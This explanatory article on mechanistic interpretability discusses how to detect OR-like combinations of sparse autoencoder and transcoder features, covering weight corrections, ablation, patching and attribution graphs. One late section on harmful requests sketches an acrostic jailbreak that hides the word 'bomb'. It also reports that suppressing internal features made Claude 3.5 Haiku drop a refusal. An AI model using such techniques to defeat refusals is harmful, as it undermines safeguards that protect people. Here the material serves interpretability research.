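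Training removes an overlap only if it does harm. If the earlier feature fires only on French poetry and the later one only on computer code, the weight between them may never affect the output. On poetry, a bias or some negative input keeps the later feature off. On code, the earlier feature is inactive, so it contributes nothing whatever the weight. Researchers call such weights interference weights. They can be large, and you can't tell them from the weights of real inputs by looking at the weights alone.

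Information about which features fire together can. One such correction, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), multiplies each virtual weight by the input's average activation, counting each token in proportion to how strongly the output fires there:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{E[z_i z_j]}{E[z_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

If input $i$ is never active when output $j$ is, the fraction is zero, and so is the connection's TWERA. In an 18-layer model, researchers ranked the inputs to a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the strongest inputs by raw weight had no obvious relation to games. Far more of the top inputs by TWERA did, and they still included the related ones from the first list, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

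That improvement is weaker evidence than it seems. Features that fire on the same tokens tend to have related meanings, so even random weights would produce a sensible-looking list when multiplied by co-activation. The correction's drawback is clearer in an invented example where an output fires at the same strength on 1,000 tokens.

| Input | Virtual weight | Active when the output fires | Strength when active | TWERA |
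|---|---|---|---|---|
| "former" | 0.50 | 500 tokens | 3 | 0.75 |
| "old" | 0.50 | 490 tokens | 3 | 0.74 |
| "young" | 0.50 | 10 tokens | 3 | 0.015 |
| unrelated feature | 0.90 | never | – | 0 |
| very common feature | 0.05 | 1,000 tokens | 20 | 1.00 |

The correction removes the unrelated feature, which had the largest weight. But it also puts "young" almost at the bottom, although "young" has the same weight and strength as the other two words and can activate the output just as well. A rare member of an OR, such as the Hindi character in the earlier case study, would nearly disappear from the ranking. The correction also moves a common feature with a tiny weight to the top. That feature may contribute that much to the total, but because it is active on every one of these tokens, it acts more like a shift in the bias than a member of the OR.

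Inputs that suppress the output also tend to disappear, because the output is off when they suppress it. The result now also depends on the choice of text, which reading the weights was mainly supposed to avoid. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and points out that TWERA values often differ considerably from the raw weights. A researcher looking for an OR probably needs both lists, the raw one to find rare members and the corrected one to see which members matter on ordinary text.

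Some researchers still prefer to work from the raw weights. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) applies this approach to vision transformers using cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can write to the outputs of several later MLPs. It treats the transcoders' fixed weights as a global map of how concepts interact, partly because attributing every interaction over a large dataset takes a lot of computation.

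### WeightLens

Golimblevskaia and colleagues take another route around interference with a method they call WeightLens. Instead of reweighting the connections, it selects the extreme ones and then tests them on the model. For each transcoder feature, it

1. multiplies the feature's encoder vector by every token embedding, and keeps tokens whose scores are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model;
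2. finds earlier features whose virtual weights are at least 3 standard deviations from the mean, and adds the tokens that describe those features;
3. runs each candidate token through the model by itself, and keeps only those that activate the feature.

The third step is important because candidates with large weights can be misleading. In a dictionary of 16,384 features with normally distributed weights, about 22 features from each earlier layer would exceed 3 standard deviations on the positive side by chance. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "all", but its strongest tokens by direct projection were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. A layer 18 feature for "all", "All" and "ALL" had a very strong weight to it and was a correct candidate.

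The result is a list of tokens that each activate the feature without any context. If the tokens have little in common, the feature is computing an OR over them. This is better evidence for each token than a weight, because the token activated the feature when the model ran. The test doesn't show that the activation came through the connection that suggested the token, or what happens when two of the tokens are present.

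WeightLens also leaves out any member that activates the feature only in context. A layer 3 feature in Gemma fires on the token "receptor" and, according to its usual description, on Python code that draws plots. It has a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". Those words did not activate the layer 3 feature on their own, so WeightLens kept "receptor" and dropped them. The real gate may be something like "receptor" OR ("plot" AND a programming context).

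Such cases are common. WeightLens found validated tokens for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. On about 250 Gemma features per layer, its descriptions matched or beat those based on top activating text at predicting inputs that would activate the feature. They did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature fires only on inputs that fit the description. We would expect low purity if a description omits some members of an OR, which would also give it low coverage.

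### Training for sparse connections

Rather than sorting through a long list afterwards, researchers can train dictionaries to have short ones. Farnik and colleagues do this by training the SAEs on either side of an MLP together. The loss includes the reconstruction errors of both SAEs and a penalty on the slopes that connect them:

$$L = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} \left|\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial f_i}\right|$$

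Here $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output, $f_i$ and $g_j$ are features before and after it, and the matrix of slopes is called the Jacobian. With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. But each SAE keeps only its $k$ strongest features, so only $k^2$ entries matter, or 1,024 for $k = 32$. This makes training practical. For Pythia-70M, a pair of these SAEs took 72 minutes to train, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

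The penalty made the Jacobians much sparser while only slightly worsening reconstruction. The effect was much stronger in trained models than in copies with random weights, which suggests that some of the sparsity comes from training. Unlike a transcoder, this method is meant to identify which few input features produced a given output feature.

For ORs, though, the penalty does little to limit the number of exclusive inputs, because it applies to one token at a time and only to active features. If an output has 25 exclusive inputs, only one is active at any token, so the penalty counts one slope, as it would for an output with a single input. A researcher therefore has to collect the large slopes from many tokens to list all the inputs. Two redundant inputs whose effects add up incur a larger penalty, because both slopes count at the same token. If the MLP caps their sum, both slopes are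 zero once the output reaches the cap, so these working connections add nothing to the penalty.

The sparsely connected transcoders that an early-stage project trained on Pythia-70M use a stricter definition. Training learns a mask of zeros and ones over the virtual weights:

$$\tilde{V}_{ij} = M_{ij}\,V_{ij}$$

Two features are then connected either in every context or in none, and a penalty keeps most of the mask at zero. For an OR of 25 exclusive inputs, the penalty now counts all 25 connections. Those inputs can also be read directly from the mask, without choosing a cut-off or waiting for each one to appear in the text.

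In the version examined most closely, the typical feature still had about 100 connections, and one that fired on capitalised words after "of" had 169. Many features had also stopped firing during training, which hurt reconstruction. The project's author expected clear gains in interpretability only below about 20 connections, which may be hard to reach for wide ORs. If the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals in general, an output that responds to animals may need hundreds of connections. A stronger penalty would reduce that number, but it would probably remove the connections to the rarest animals first, since losing them adds the least to the reconstruction error.

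## How should ablation be used to test an OR?

Activation counts and weights can suggest which features an OR combines. To test whether a candidate feature switches the output on, a researcher has to change it and run the model again. Researchers usually remove one feature at a time, as in the GPT-2 ablations by Balcells and colleagues, but for some ORs this doesn't change the output at all.

### Removing and adding inputs

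In the capped sum $y = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs at strength 1, the inputs add up to 2 and the output is capped at 1. Removing either input leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change. Removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who removed only one input at a time would conclude that neither matters.

The gradient, which is zero above the cap, predicts no effect even from removing both.

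If both inputs start at zero, adding either one switches the output on, and then adding the other changes nothing. The table compares an OR with a plain sum and an AND. The "remove" columns start with both inputs on, and the "add" columns start with both off.

| Function | Remove one | Remove both | Add one | Add both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum | −1 | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| AND | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

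For an OR, removing both inputs has a larger effect than the sum of the two single removals, and adding both has a smaller effect than the sum of the two single additions. An AND has the opposite pattern.

Real cases may be only partly saturated. If the inputs have strengths 1 and 0.4, removing the stronger one lowers the output by 0.6, while removing the weaker one has no effect. Ablation would then reveal only the stronger input, even though the weaker one also raises the output when it is alone.

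Single ablation misses redundant inputs, but it finds exclusive ones. On the word "old", only the "old" feature is active, so removing it switches the output off. Repeating the test on "former" and "young" finds the other two inputs. However, removing the only active input has the same effect on a sum as on an OR, so this test can confirm the list of inputs but not how the layer combines them.

Philosophers call the redundant case overdetermination. For example, two rocks hit a bottle at once, and either one alone would have broken it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that methods based on single interventions will systematically miss such causes in neural networks. But Mueller adds that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several causes usually add, so each can still be detected. Complete saturation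 may therefore be rare.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model in which ablating a single unit failed to reveal a feature's importance. The model's MLP layers contain explicit logic operations, and one unit distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating that unit barely changed the model's predictions, but removing the whole function-or-content direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. Many units evidently carry this feature, although the result doesn't show that any one of them is sufficient to represent it.

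It is feasible to search for redundant inputs by removing features in combination at one token at a time. Removing an inactive feature does nothing, so only the active features need testing. If 20 features are active at a token, they form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, whereas a full dictionary of 24,576 features has about 302 million pairs. Insertions are harder to search, because any feature in the dictionary could be inserted.

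### Noising and denoising

Researchers often replace activations with values from a second run of the model rather than with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If we want to know how the model produces "Rome", the first is the clean prompt and the second is the corrupted prompt.

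Noising tests whether a clean activation is necessary by replacing it with the activation from the corrupted run and checking whether the model stops producing the right answer. Denoising tests whether the clean activation is sufficient by copying it into the corrupted run and checking whether the right answer comes back.

For an OR, noising one input has no effect because the other input is still clean, while denoising either input restores the output. For an AND, noising either input breaks the output, but denoising only one does not restore it. Neither method is better in general.

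The same applies to features, such as the redundant "Paris" and French-city inputs to a feature for France. In a run on "Paris", replacing just one of these inputs with its value from a run on "London" leaves the France feature on. Copying either input's value from the "Paris" run into the "London" run should switch the France feature on, unless something about "London" suppresses it.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built an OR gate from two attention heads in a one-layer toy transformer and tried to recover it with three automated search methods. None of them found both inputs. The paper also reports that later gradient methods worked well on other circuits but were no better at finding ORs.

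A gradient taken in the denoising direction does better. If both inputs to the capped sum start at zero, the slope for each is 1, so the gradient correctly predicts that adding either will switch the output on. It still wrongly predicts that adding both will give 2.

### Sorting the gates in GPT-2 small

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues use the difference between noising and denoising to sort connections. They treat a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever one node's output is an input to another. Several nodes that send to the same receiver form an AND, OR or ADDER gate, the same three types as in the study's toy transformer.

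One method searches for important edges twice, once by noising and once by denoising. It classifies edges found only by noising as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges.

They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks. The model had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", choose a later year for the end of a war, and choose a pronoun that agrees with a noun. They used three search methods:

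- ACDC tests edges one after another, and permanently discards each one whose removal has little effect.
- EAP estimates the effects of all edges from gradients.
- EdgePruning learns a mask that keeps some edges and drops others.

With noising on a toy OR gate, ACDC found only one of the two inputs, because it discarded whichever it tested first and the other then became essential. EdgePruning also found only one, and which one it found depended on the mask's starting values. EAP found neither. With denoising, all three methods found both inputs.

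Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges leading to the same receiver in GPT-2 small and measured how much the model's predictions changed on the "Mary and John" task. They repeated this 30 times for each receiver. Removing one AND edge had about the same effect as removing two, while removing two ADDER edges had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect.

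They also compared whole circuits at six sizes between 100 and 5,000 edges. A complete circuit should include every important path, so removing it should badly damage the model's performance. Circuits found with noising and denoising together did more damage when removed than circuits of the same size found with noising alone, and the gap was largest for EAP. The combined circuits weren't noticeably better at reproducing the model's behaviour by themselves. We'd expect this, because a circuit needs only one input of an OR to reproduce the behaviour.

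The combined circuits also varied less between runs. With 1,000 edges on the "Mary and John" task and 30 random seeds, the average number of differences between two EdgePruning circuits was about 90 lower with the combined method. This amounts to about 45 edges, since replacing one edge with another counts as two differences. The reduction was about 22 differences for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to noising, which they say selects arbitrarily among the inputs of an OR. That fits the small reduction for EAP, which finds none of those inputs. But the combined version of EdgePruning averages two masks, which would probably make the results more stable even if the model had no ORs.

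The types of heads in each gate are more convincing evidence. OR edges into a receiver nearly always came from heads with the same function, while AND edges usually came from heads with different functions. An earlier study of the task had identified these functions, so the sorting method didn't determine them.

The study's nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, though, not SAE features, which limits what it can show about feature ORs. An OR of "former", "old" and "young" would happen inside a single MLP node, where the graph can't show it. Chen and colleagues mention combining their method with SAEs as future work.

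The other limit is that Chen and colleagues selected the gates with the same kind of intervention they then used to confirm them. An edge counts as an OR edge partly because noising it alone has little effect, so removing it alone should also have little effect. The real test of an OR is whether removing all its inputs together has a large effect. They also used the difference between removing one and two edges to check how large the noising and denoising circuits should be relative to each other, so this check relies on the same pattern.

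The sorting rule can mislabel ORs too. With ACDC, noising keeps one input of a two-input OR and denoising keeps both, so the rule would label one edge OR and the other ADDER. The problem is bigger for inputs that never occur together. Removing the only active input switches the output off and inserting it switches the output on, so both methods keep it. The rule would label "former", "old" and "young" as ADDER edges even if the MLP capped their sum.

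*CLUE* (2025) later applied the method to unlearning, which means making a model forget selected knowledge, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) applied it to changes during post-training.

### A full test for a three-input OR

A test of a specific OR can be much more direct, because the candidate inputs are already known. Before starting, the researcher should decide when the output counts as on, and measure each input's typical strength on ordinary text. For an output feature with inputs A, B and C, the researcher would then

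1. remove each input at tokens where it is active;
2. remove the inactive inputs at the same tokens, as a control;
3. insert each input alone, at its typical strength, at neutral tokens where the inputs and the output are all off;
4. insert each pair, and then all three, and compare the results with a sum, a maximum and a capped sum;
5. repeat the removals and insertions with random features of similar frequency and strength.

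Steps 1 and 3 follow Mueller's advice to both remove active components and insert inactive ones. Setting a removed feature to zero is reasonable here because SAE features are usually zero.

Researchers should measure the output feature, not the model's next-word prediction. Mueller shows why with a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia-70M. The original search kept only features that affected the prediction, and the resulting circuit had no inputs to a feature for "the next item in a sequence". When Mueller searched for causes of that feature instead, the new circuit included features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

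Measuring the output immediately after the layer also avoids interference from backup components. When researchers remove an important attention head, later heads sometimes compensate for part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where later heads restored about 70% of the lost effect.

If the output dictionary describes the residual stream, an inserted feature could also affect the dictionary's features without passing through the MLP. The researcher can prevent this by changing only the MLP's input and leaving the rest of the stream unchanged, which is a form of path patching.

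For step 4, suppose that inserting A, B and C alone raises the output's score by 2.0, 1.6 and 1.0. Suppose also that the score never rises by more than 2.4, however strong a single input is. The three functions then predict different results:

| Inserted | Sum | Maximum | Capped sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| A and C | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| B and C | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| A, B and C | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

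B and C are the hardest pair for telling a sum from a capped sum, because the two predictions differ by only 0.2. A and B would be a better choice. Finding a cap with a single input doesn't show that the layer caps the sum, because it could cap each input separately and then add them.

These scores should come from before the output SAE's ReLU. After the ReLU, the SAE's threshold makes the output for a pair larger than the sum of the separate outputs, so a layer that only adds could look like a partial AND.

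With $p$ for the score before the ReLU, and $p_0$ for its value at the neutral token, the interaction between A and B is

$$I_{AB} = p_{AB} - p_A - p_B + p_0$$

It is zero for a sum, negative for an OR and positive for an AND. For the capped sum in the example, it is $2.4 - 3.6 = -1.2$.

A small negative interaction can also come from the rescaling in layer normalisation. Suppose the stream has length 10, and each inserted feature adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to everything else. One insertion increases the stream's length to 11.2, and two increase it to 12.2. After rescaling, two equal inputs contribute only 1.83 times as much as one, so even a linear layer's output falls 9% short of a sum. If inserting a random feature from step 5 weakens A's effect as much as inserting B does, the shortfall doesn't come from an OR of A and B.

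Random controls should resemble the selected features, since removing a stronger feature usually does more damage. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) matches the two on how often and how strongly they are active. In one task, removing nine selected features reduced a model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine matched features left it at 93.6% on average.

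The possible results have different meanings:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Removing an active input switches the output off | The output needs that input at those tokens |
| Removing an active input changes nothing | Another input is redundant with it, the SAE missed part of it, or the link is only a correlation |
| Removing an inactive input changes the output | The procedure itself disturbs the model |
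| Each input alone switches the output on | Each is enough at that strength |
| Only pairs switch the output on | The gate is an AND of two inputs or a majority vote |
| Pairs match the sum | The layer adds its inputs, and "OR" describes only whether the output is on |
| Pairs match the maximum or the capped sum | The layer limits the output as an OR would |
| A pair gives less than either input alone | The gate resembles an XOR, or the inputs suppress each other |
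| Random features have similar effects | The response isn't specific to the proposed inputs |

For "former, old, young", ablation will probably show that each input alone is enough to activate the output and that the effect of each pair is the sum of its two individual effects. These inputs are mutually exclusive, so there was little pressure during training to cap their combined effect. This result would confirm that the three features activate the output, but not that the layer does anything a weighted sum couldn't do.

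### Keeping the reconstruction error fixed

An SAE never reproduces the stream exactly. If $x$ is the original vector and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction, the error is $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$. Passing $\hat{x}$ to the model in place of $x$ would change the MLP's input before the researcher had removed anything. Poduval and colleagues point out that the problem grows when researchers do this at several layers, because each later SAE receives inputs that earlier replacements have altered.

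The solution is to change only the features under test. If feature $i$ has strength $z_i$ and the researcher wants it to be $z_i'$, the new vector is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \sum_i (z_i' - z_i)\, d_i$$

where the sum includes only those features. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) removes features this way, by subtracting their contributions from the original stream. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* instead adds the original error back after decoding, as Balcells and colleagues did. The two methods give the same result, because the decoder is linear.

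With this formula, removing an inactive feature changes nothing by definition, since $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are both zero. Step 2 therefore only checks for mistakes in the code. The matched random features are the more informative control.

Keeping the error fixed can leave part of the input in place, because the error may contain some of it. If an L1 penalty makes the SAE report 4 for "old" when the true strength is 5, removing the feature leaves a strength of 1 in the stream. The output might stay on, and the researcher could mistake this for redundancy. Removing everything along the feature's direction would remove the remainder, but also parts of other features that overlap with that direction. If the output stays on after both kinds of removal, redundancy is a more plausible explanation.

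### When inserted pairs are unnatural

Inserting "former" and "old" together creates a vector that probably never occurred in training. The result shows what the weights do with that vector, but it may be weak evidence of how the model handles real text.

Large interventions can also break the model for reasons unrelated to the pair. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) strongly suppressed three features, two at a time. Most outputs stayed readable on simple prompts such as recipes, but suppressing any pair broke the model's explanation of an engine. Suppressing any one of the three twice as strongly also broke it, so the breakdown doesn't seem to depend on a particular combination.

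A researcher can reduce this risk by keeping strengths within their normal range and by adding "young" to a real "old" token, which needs only one insertion. They can also search the text for tokens where two of the inputs are already active together. Even a few would show whether the insertions give realistic results.

Redundant inputs pose the opposite problem. "Paris" naturally activates both the word feature and the French-city feature, so having both active is realistic, but having the word feature active without the city feature is not.

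### The closest published experiments

No published study appears to have run the whole test on features in a language model, but a few have done parts of it.

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. For eight groups of three related SAE features, Kendiukhov removed each feature, each pair and all three, and measured the effect on SAE features in a later layer. In 94% of the measured cases, removing all three had less effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Among features from the same biological pathway, the combined effect was 59% of that sum on average.

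Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, and as evidence that the model has no gates that need several features at once. But in the table of removals near the start of this section, removing all the inputs of a redundant OR has a larger effect than the sum of the single removals, while removing all three inputs of an AND has only a third of the summed effect. The result therefore looks more like an AND than an OR. It could also come from a chain, because the three features in each group were in layers 0, 5 and 11, and removing the earliest may already have weakened the others. Kendiukhov measured effects in standard deviations, which may not add exactly, and didn't insert the features where they were inactive.

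*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a circuit in Gemma 3 27B that resembles an inverted OR. Researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Different concepts activated different "evidence carrier" features, which suppressed a shared set of "gate" features that promote the answer "No". A gate feature would therefore be off when any of several carriers is strongly active. To test whether the circuit behaves this way, a researcher would have to compare the effect of two carriers together with the effect of each alone.

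The best existing method for measuring such combinations comes from Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They took the 16 most active SAE features at a token, kept or removed random subsets of them, and held everything else fixed, including the reconstruction error. They tried 384 subsets for each prompt, using 256 to fit a model that adds up the features' separate effects and the other 128 to test it. They then fitted a second model that also includes an effect for each pair of features.

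Their main measure is the share of the variation in the model's behaviour that the additive fit can't explain. If all feature combinations were equally likely, this share would be one-third for an exact OR of two features and 57% for an OR of three. In one of their 18 main comparisons, on subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median share was only about 2%. The share was also small in many of the others, although adding pairs improved the ranking of feature combinations in all 18.

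These small values suggest that the effects of features active at the same token mostly add. This agrees with Mueller's view that complete redundancy is uncommon, but an OR of two minor features could easily go unnoticed among 16. The measure would be one-third for an AND as well as an OR, because it squares the interactions, which removes their signs. To find ORs, a researcher would have to look for negative pair effects in the fitted model.

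Ma and colleagues also measured the model's behaviour rather than the activation of an output feature, so later layers could add or hide interactions. Their method could be adapted to measure an output feature right after an MLP. Testing "former", "old" and "young" would still require insertions, because those features would rarely, if ever, be among the 16 most active at the same token.

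## Do larger models combine features in this way?

The clearest candidates for an OR so far come from small models such as Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced a way to map how features activate one another in larger models and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. The resulting maps, called attribution graphs, contain many places where several specific features contribute to a general one, but only some of these look like an OR on closer inspection.

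### Attribution graphs

The method starts with a single cross-layer transcoder that replaces all of the model's MLPs. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. For a given prompt, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and the layer normalisation scale at their values from the real model, and add the transcoder's errors back as constants. As with ordinary transcoders, each feature's score before its activation function is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and errors. Each contribution becomes an arrow in a graph. Some connections pass through attention, so a feature's inputs can come from earlier tokens. Pruning then removes about 90% of the graph's nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

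A graph shows only the features that are active on one prompt. If an output feature has ten mutually exclusive inputs, only one appears, so finding the other nine requires either the virtual weights or graphs from several prompts.

When several arrows do lead to the same feature, the inputs are active together, and each may be too weak to activate it alone. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a companion study of Haiku, gives a medical example. The prompt describes a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and raised liver enzymes. Features for these facts activate features for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, and the pregnancy features contribute most. But pregnancy alone presumably doesn't activate the preeclampsia features, or they would fire in every text about pregnancy. The contributions seem to add up, which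 is closer to a weighted vote than an OR.

### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is a much better case, because researchers can test a feature on every problem in a fixed set. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main routes to the answer. One estimates the sum at about 92, and the other computes its last digit. In the second route, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95.

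Ten ordered pairs of digits have a sum ending in 5: 0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 3+2, 4+1, 5+0, 6+9, 7+8, 8+7 and 9+6. Each pair is an AND, since both digits have to be right, and the sum feature is an OR over the pairs. If $a_i$ means that the first number ends in $i$, and $b_j$ that the second ends in $j$, then

$$\text{sum ends in 5} = (a_0 \wedge b_5) \vee (a_1 \wedge b_4) \vee \dots \vee (a_9 \wedge b_6)$$

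Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs the intermediate step. Suppose a feature read the two digits directly. Its score would be a term for the first digit plus a term for the second, $h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$, and therefore

$$h(6,9) + h(7,8) = h(6,8) + h(7,9)$$

because both sides contain the same terms. If the feature fires on 6+9 and 7+8, the left side is positive, so at least one score on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also fire on 6+8 or 7+9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. No feature can detect sums ending in 5 in one step, but it can if earlier features have already identified the pairs.

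Lindsey and colleagues describe the lookup feature as responding to 6 and 9 in either order. By the same argument, a feature that read the digits directly and fired on both 6+9 and 9+6 would also have to fire on 6+6 or 9+9. So either the lookup feature fires on at least one of those too, or it takes input from other features that already combine the two numbers. If every lookup feature covers both orders, the OR needs only five inputs instead of ten.

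Each problem has exactly one pair of last digits, so the pairs are exclusive and the sum feature doesn't need a cap. The AND is the difficult, nonlinear step.

### How strong is the evidence for the addition OR?

The evidence for the pattern is unusually good because Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. A lookup feature appears in these plots as isolated points that repeat every ten numbers, and a sum feature appears as diagonal lines. Ten ordered pairs of final digits give a sum ending in 5, and each pair accounts for 100 problems, so a perfect feature for sums ending in 5 would fire on exactly 1,000 problems.

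The researchers also used the plots to correct some labels. Working only from ordinary text, they had labeled one feature as detecting sums ending in 5, because of the numbers that followed it. But the feature detects 6+9, which is only one input to the OR for sums ending in 5.

The weights support the same reading. Features that make the model output a number ending in 5 receive input from features for 6+9, 7+8 and similar pairs. The researchers considered only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems, which removes much of the interference. In a smaller, 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features.

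They also intervened on 36+59, setting groups of features to the negative of their original values:

| Suppressed features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| number ending in 6 | 98 instead of 95 |
| number ending in 9 | 91 instead of 95 |
| lookup feature for 6+9 | spreads over a range of about 5 |
| sum ending in 95 | spreads over a wider range |

Suppressing either digit also suppressed the lookup feature and the features for sums ending in 5 and 95, but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. The answer 98 ends in 8, as 9+9 does, as if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the digits.

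Negative suppression is a poor way to tell an AND from an OR. Suppose both inputs to a gate have strength 1:

| Gate | Output before | One input set to 0 | One input set to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Setting one input to zero distinguishes an AND gate from an OR gate, because only the AND switches off. But setting it to −1 cancels the other input, so both gates switch off. The evidence that the lookup feature is an AND therefore comes mainly from the plots.

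Ameisen and colleagues also point out that while attention is frozen, suppressing a feature is almost certain to change the features it connects to directly, because the graph and the intervention use the same weights. The drop in the sum feature after its lookup feature was suppressed is therefore weak confirmation, and the changed answers are stronger evidence.

The most useful intervention for studying an OR was on a journal citation. The 6+9 feature is also active when Haiku completes the year in a citation of volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6+9 feature with one for 9+9, Haiku's most likely answer changed from 1995 to 1998, which had a probability of 67%. This shows that inserting a lookup feature can produce the last digit of its sum.

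The same swap could test the OR. Replacing 6+9 with 7+8 would change the lookup feature, but the year should still be 1995. That result would show directly that two different pairs lead to the same output.

### Harmful requests

Haiku has features that are active on many kinds of harmful request and lead to a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues traced the global connections backwards from one of these features, using the TWERA correction, and found that its inputs included features for specific harms, such as blackmail, assassination and backdoors in computer systems. Several specific features therefore feed a general one, as an OR would require.

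Most of the specific features are active in ordinary documents, but the general ones are active mainly when a user asks an assistant for something harmful. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about separate harms in pretraining, and that later training connects this knowledge to general features for harmful requests.

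A mention of blackmail in a novel shouldn't lead to a refusal, so a harm alone can't be enough. The gate is more likely to be

$$(\text{blackmail} \vee \text{assassination} \vee \text{hacking} \vee \dots) \wedge \text{request to an assistant}$$

The interventions mostly fit this. One prompt asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku refuses, although it will write an advertisement for either product alone. Suppressing the features for the danger of mixing them made it write the advertisement. Suppressing the features for a conversation between a human and an assistant made it give a safety warning instead of its usual refusal. Both sets of features seem necessary for the usual refusal, but these interventions also used negative values, so they have the same weakness as the addition interventions.

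One experiment tested whether a specific harm is enough to trigger a refusal. In a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), the user hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asks how to make one. Haiku spells out the word and starts to answer before it refuses. When the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature on the spelled-out word, features for harmful requests switched on and Haiku could refuse immediately. Features for bombs in general raised the probability of a refusal to at most 6%, however strongly the researchers activated them.

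So the inputs to this OR may themselves be ANDs, such as "make" and "bomb", like the digit pairs. But the inserted feature was ten times as strong as when Haiku later wrote "To make a bomb", and Haiku refused only when its attention patterns could change. The result shows that one specific harm can activate the general features in a suitable context, but not that it does so at normal strength or through an MLP alone.

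To support the OR, the same test would have to work for several harms and the same general feature, but it isn't clear that a single general feature exists. Using 200 harmful prompts from the Sorry-Bench benchmark, Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. These features fell into several loose groups, and prompts about blackmail might activate one group while prompts about weapons activate another.

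Harmful requests are a better place than addition to look for a true OR because harms, unlike digit pairs, can occur together. If a request involves both hacking and blackmail, a researcher could compare the general feature's activation on that request with its activation on each harm alone to see whether the model caps the sum.

### One concept in several languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each graph, features for the word "opposite" in that language lead to antonym features that are active in all three languages. Other shared features represent smallness and largeness. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in all three pruned graphs.

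A shared antonym feature could therefore be an OR of "opposite" in English, French or Chinese. The three prompts show the pattern for one language at a time, and these are the cases that matter because the inputs rarely occur together.

The interventions mostly tested something else, namely what the shared features do once they are active:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace antonym features with synonym features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
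| Replace smallness features with features for heat | The word for "cold" in the prompt's language |
| Replace the features that track the prompt's language | The word for "large" in the new language |

The replacement features for synonyms and heat came from English prompts but worked in all three languages, which is good evidence that the concepts are shared. This shows that one concept can produce words in several languages, but for an OR, words in any of those languages would have to activate the same concept. To show that, researchers would need to insert the French "opposite" features into a neutral text and check whether the shared antonym features activate, then do the same with the English and Chinese features.

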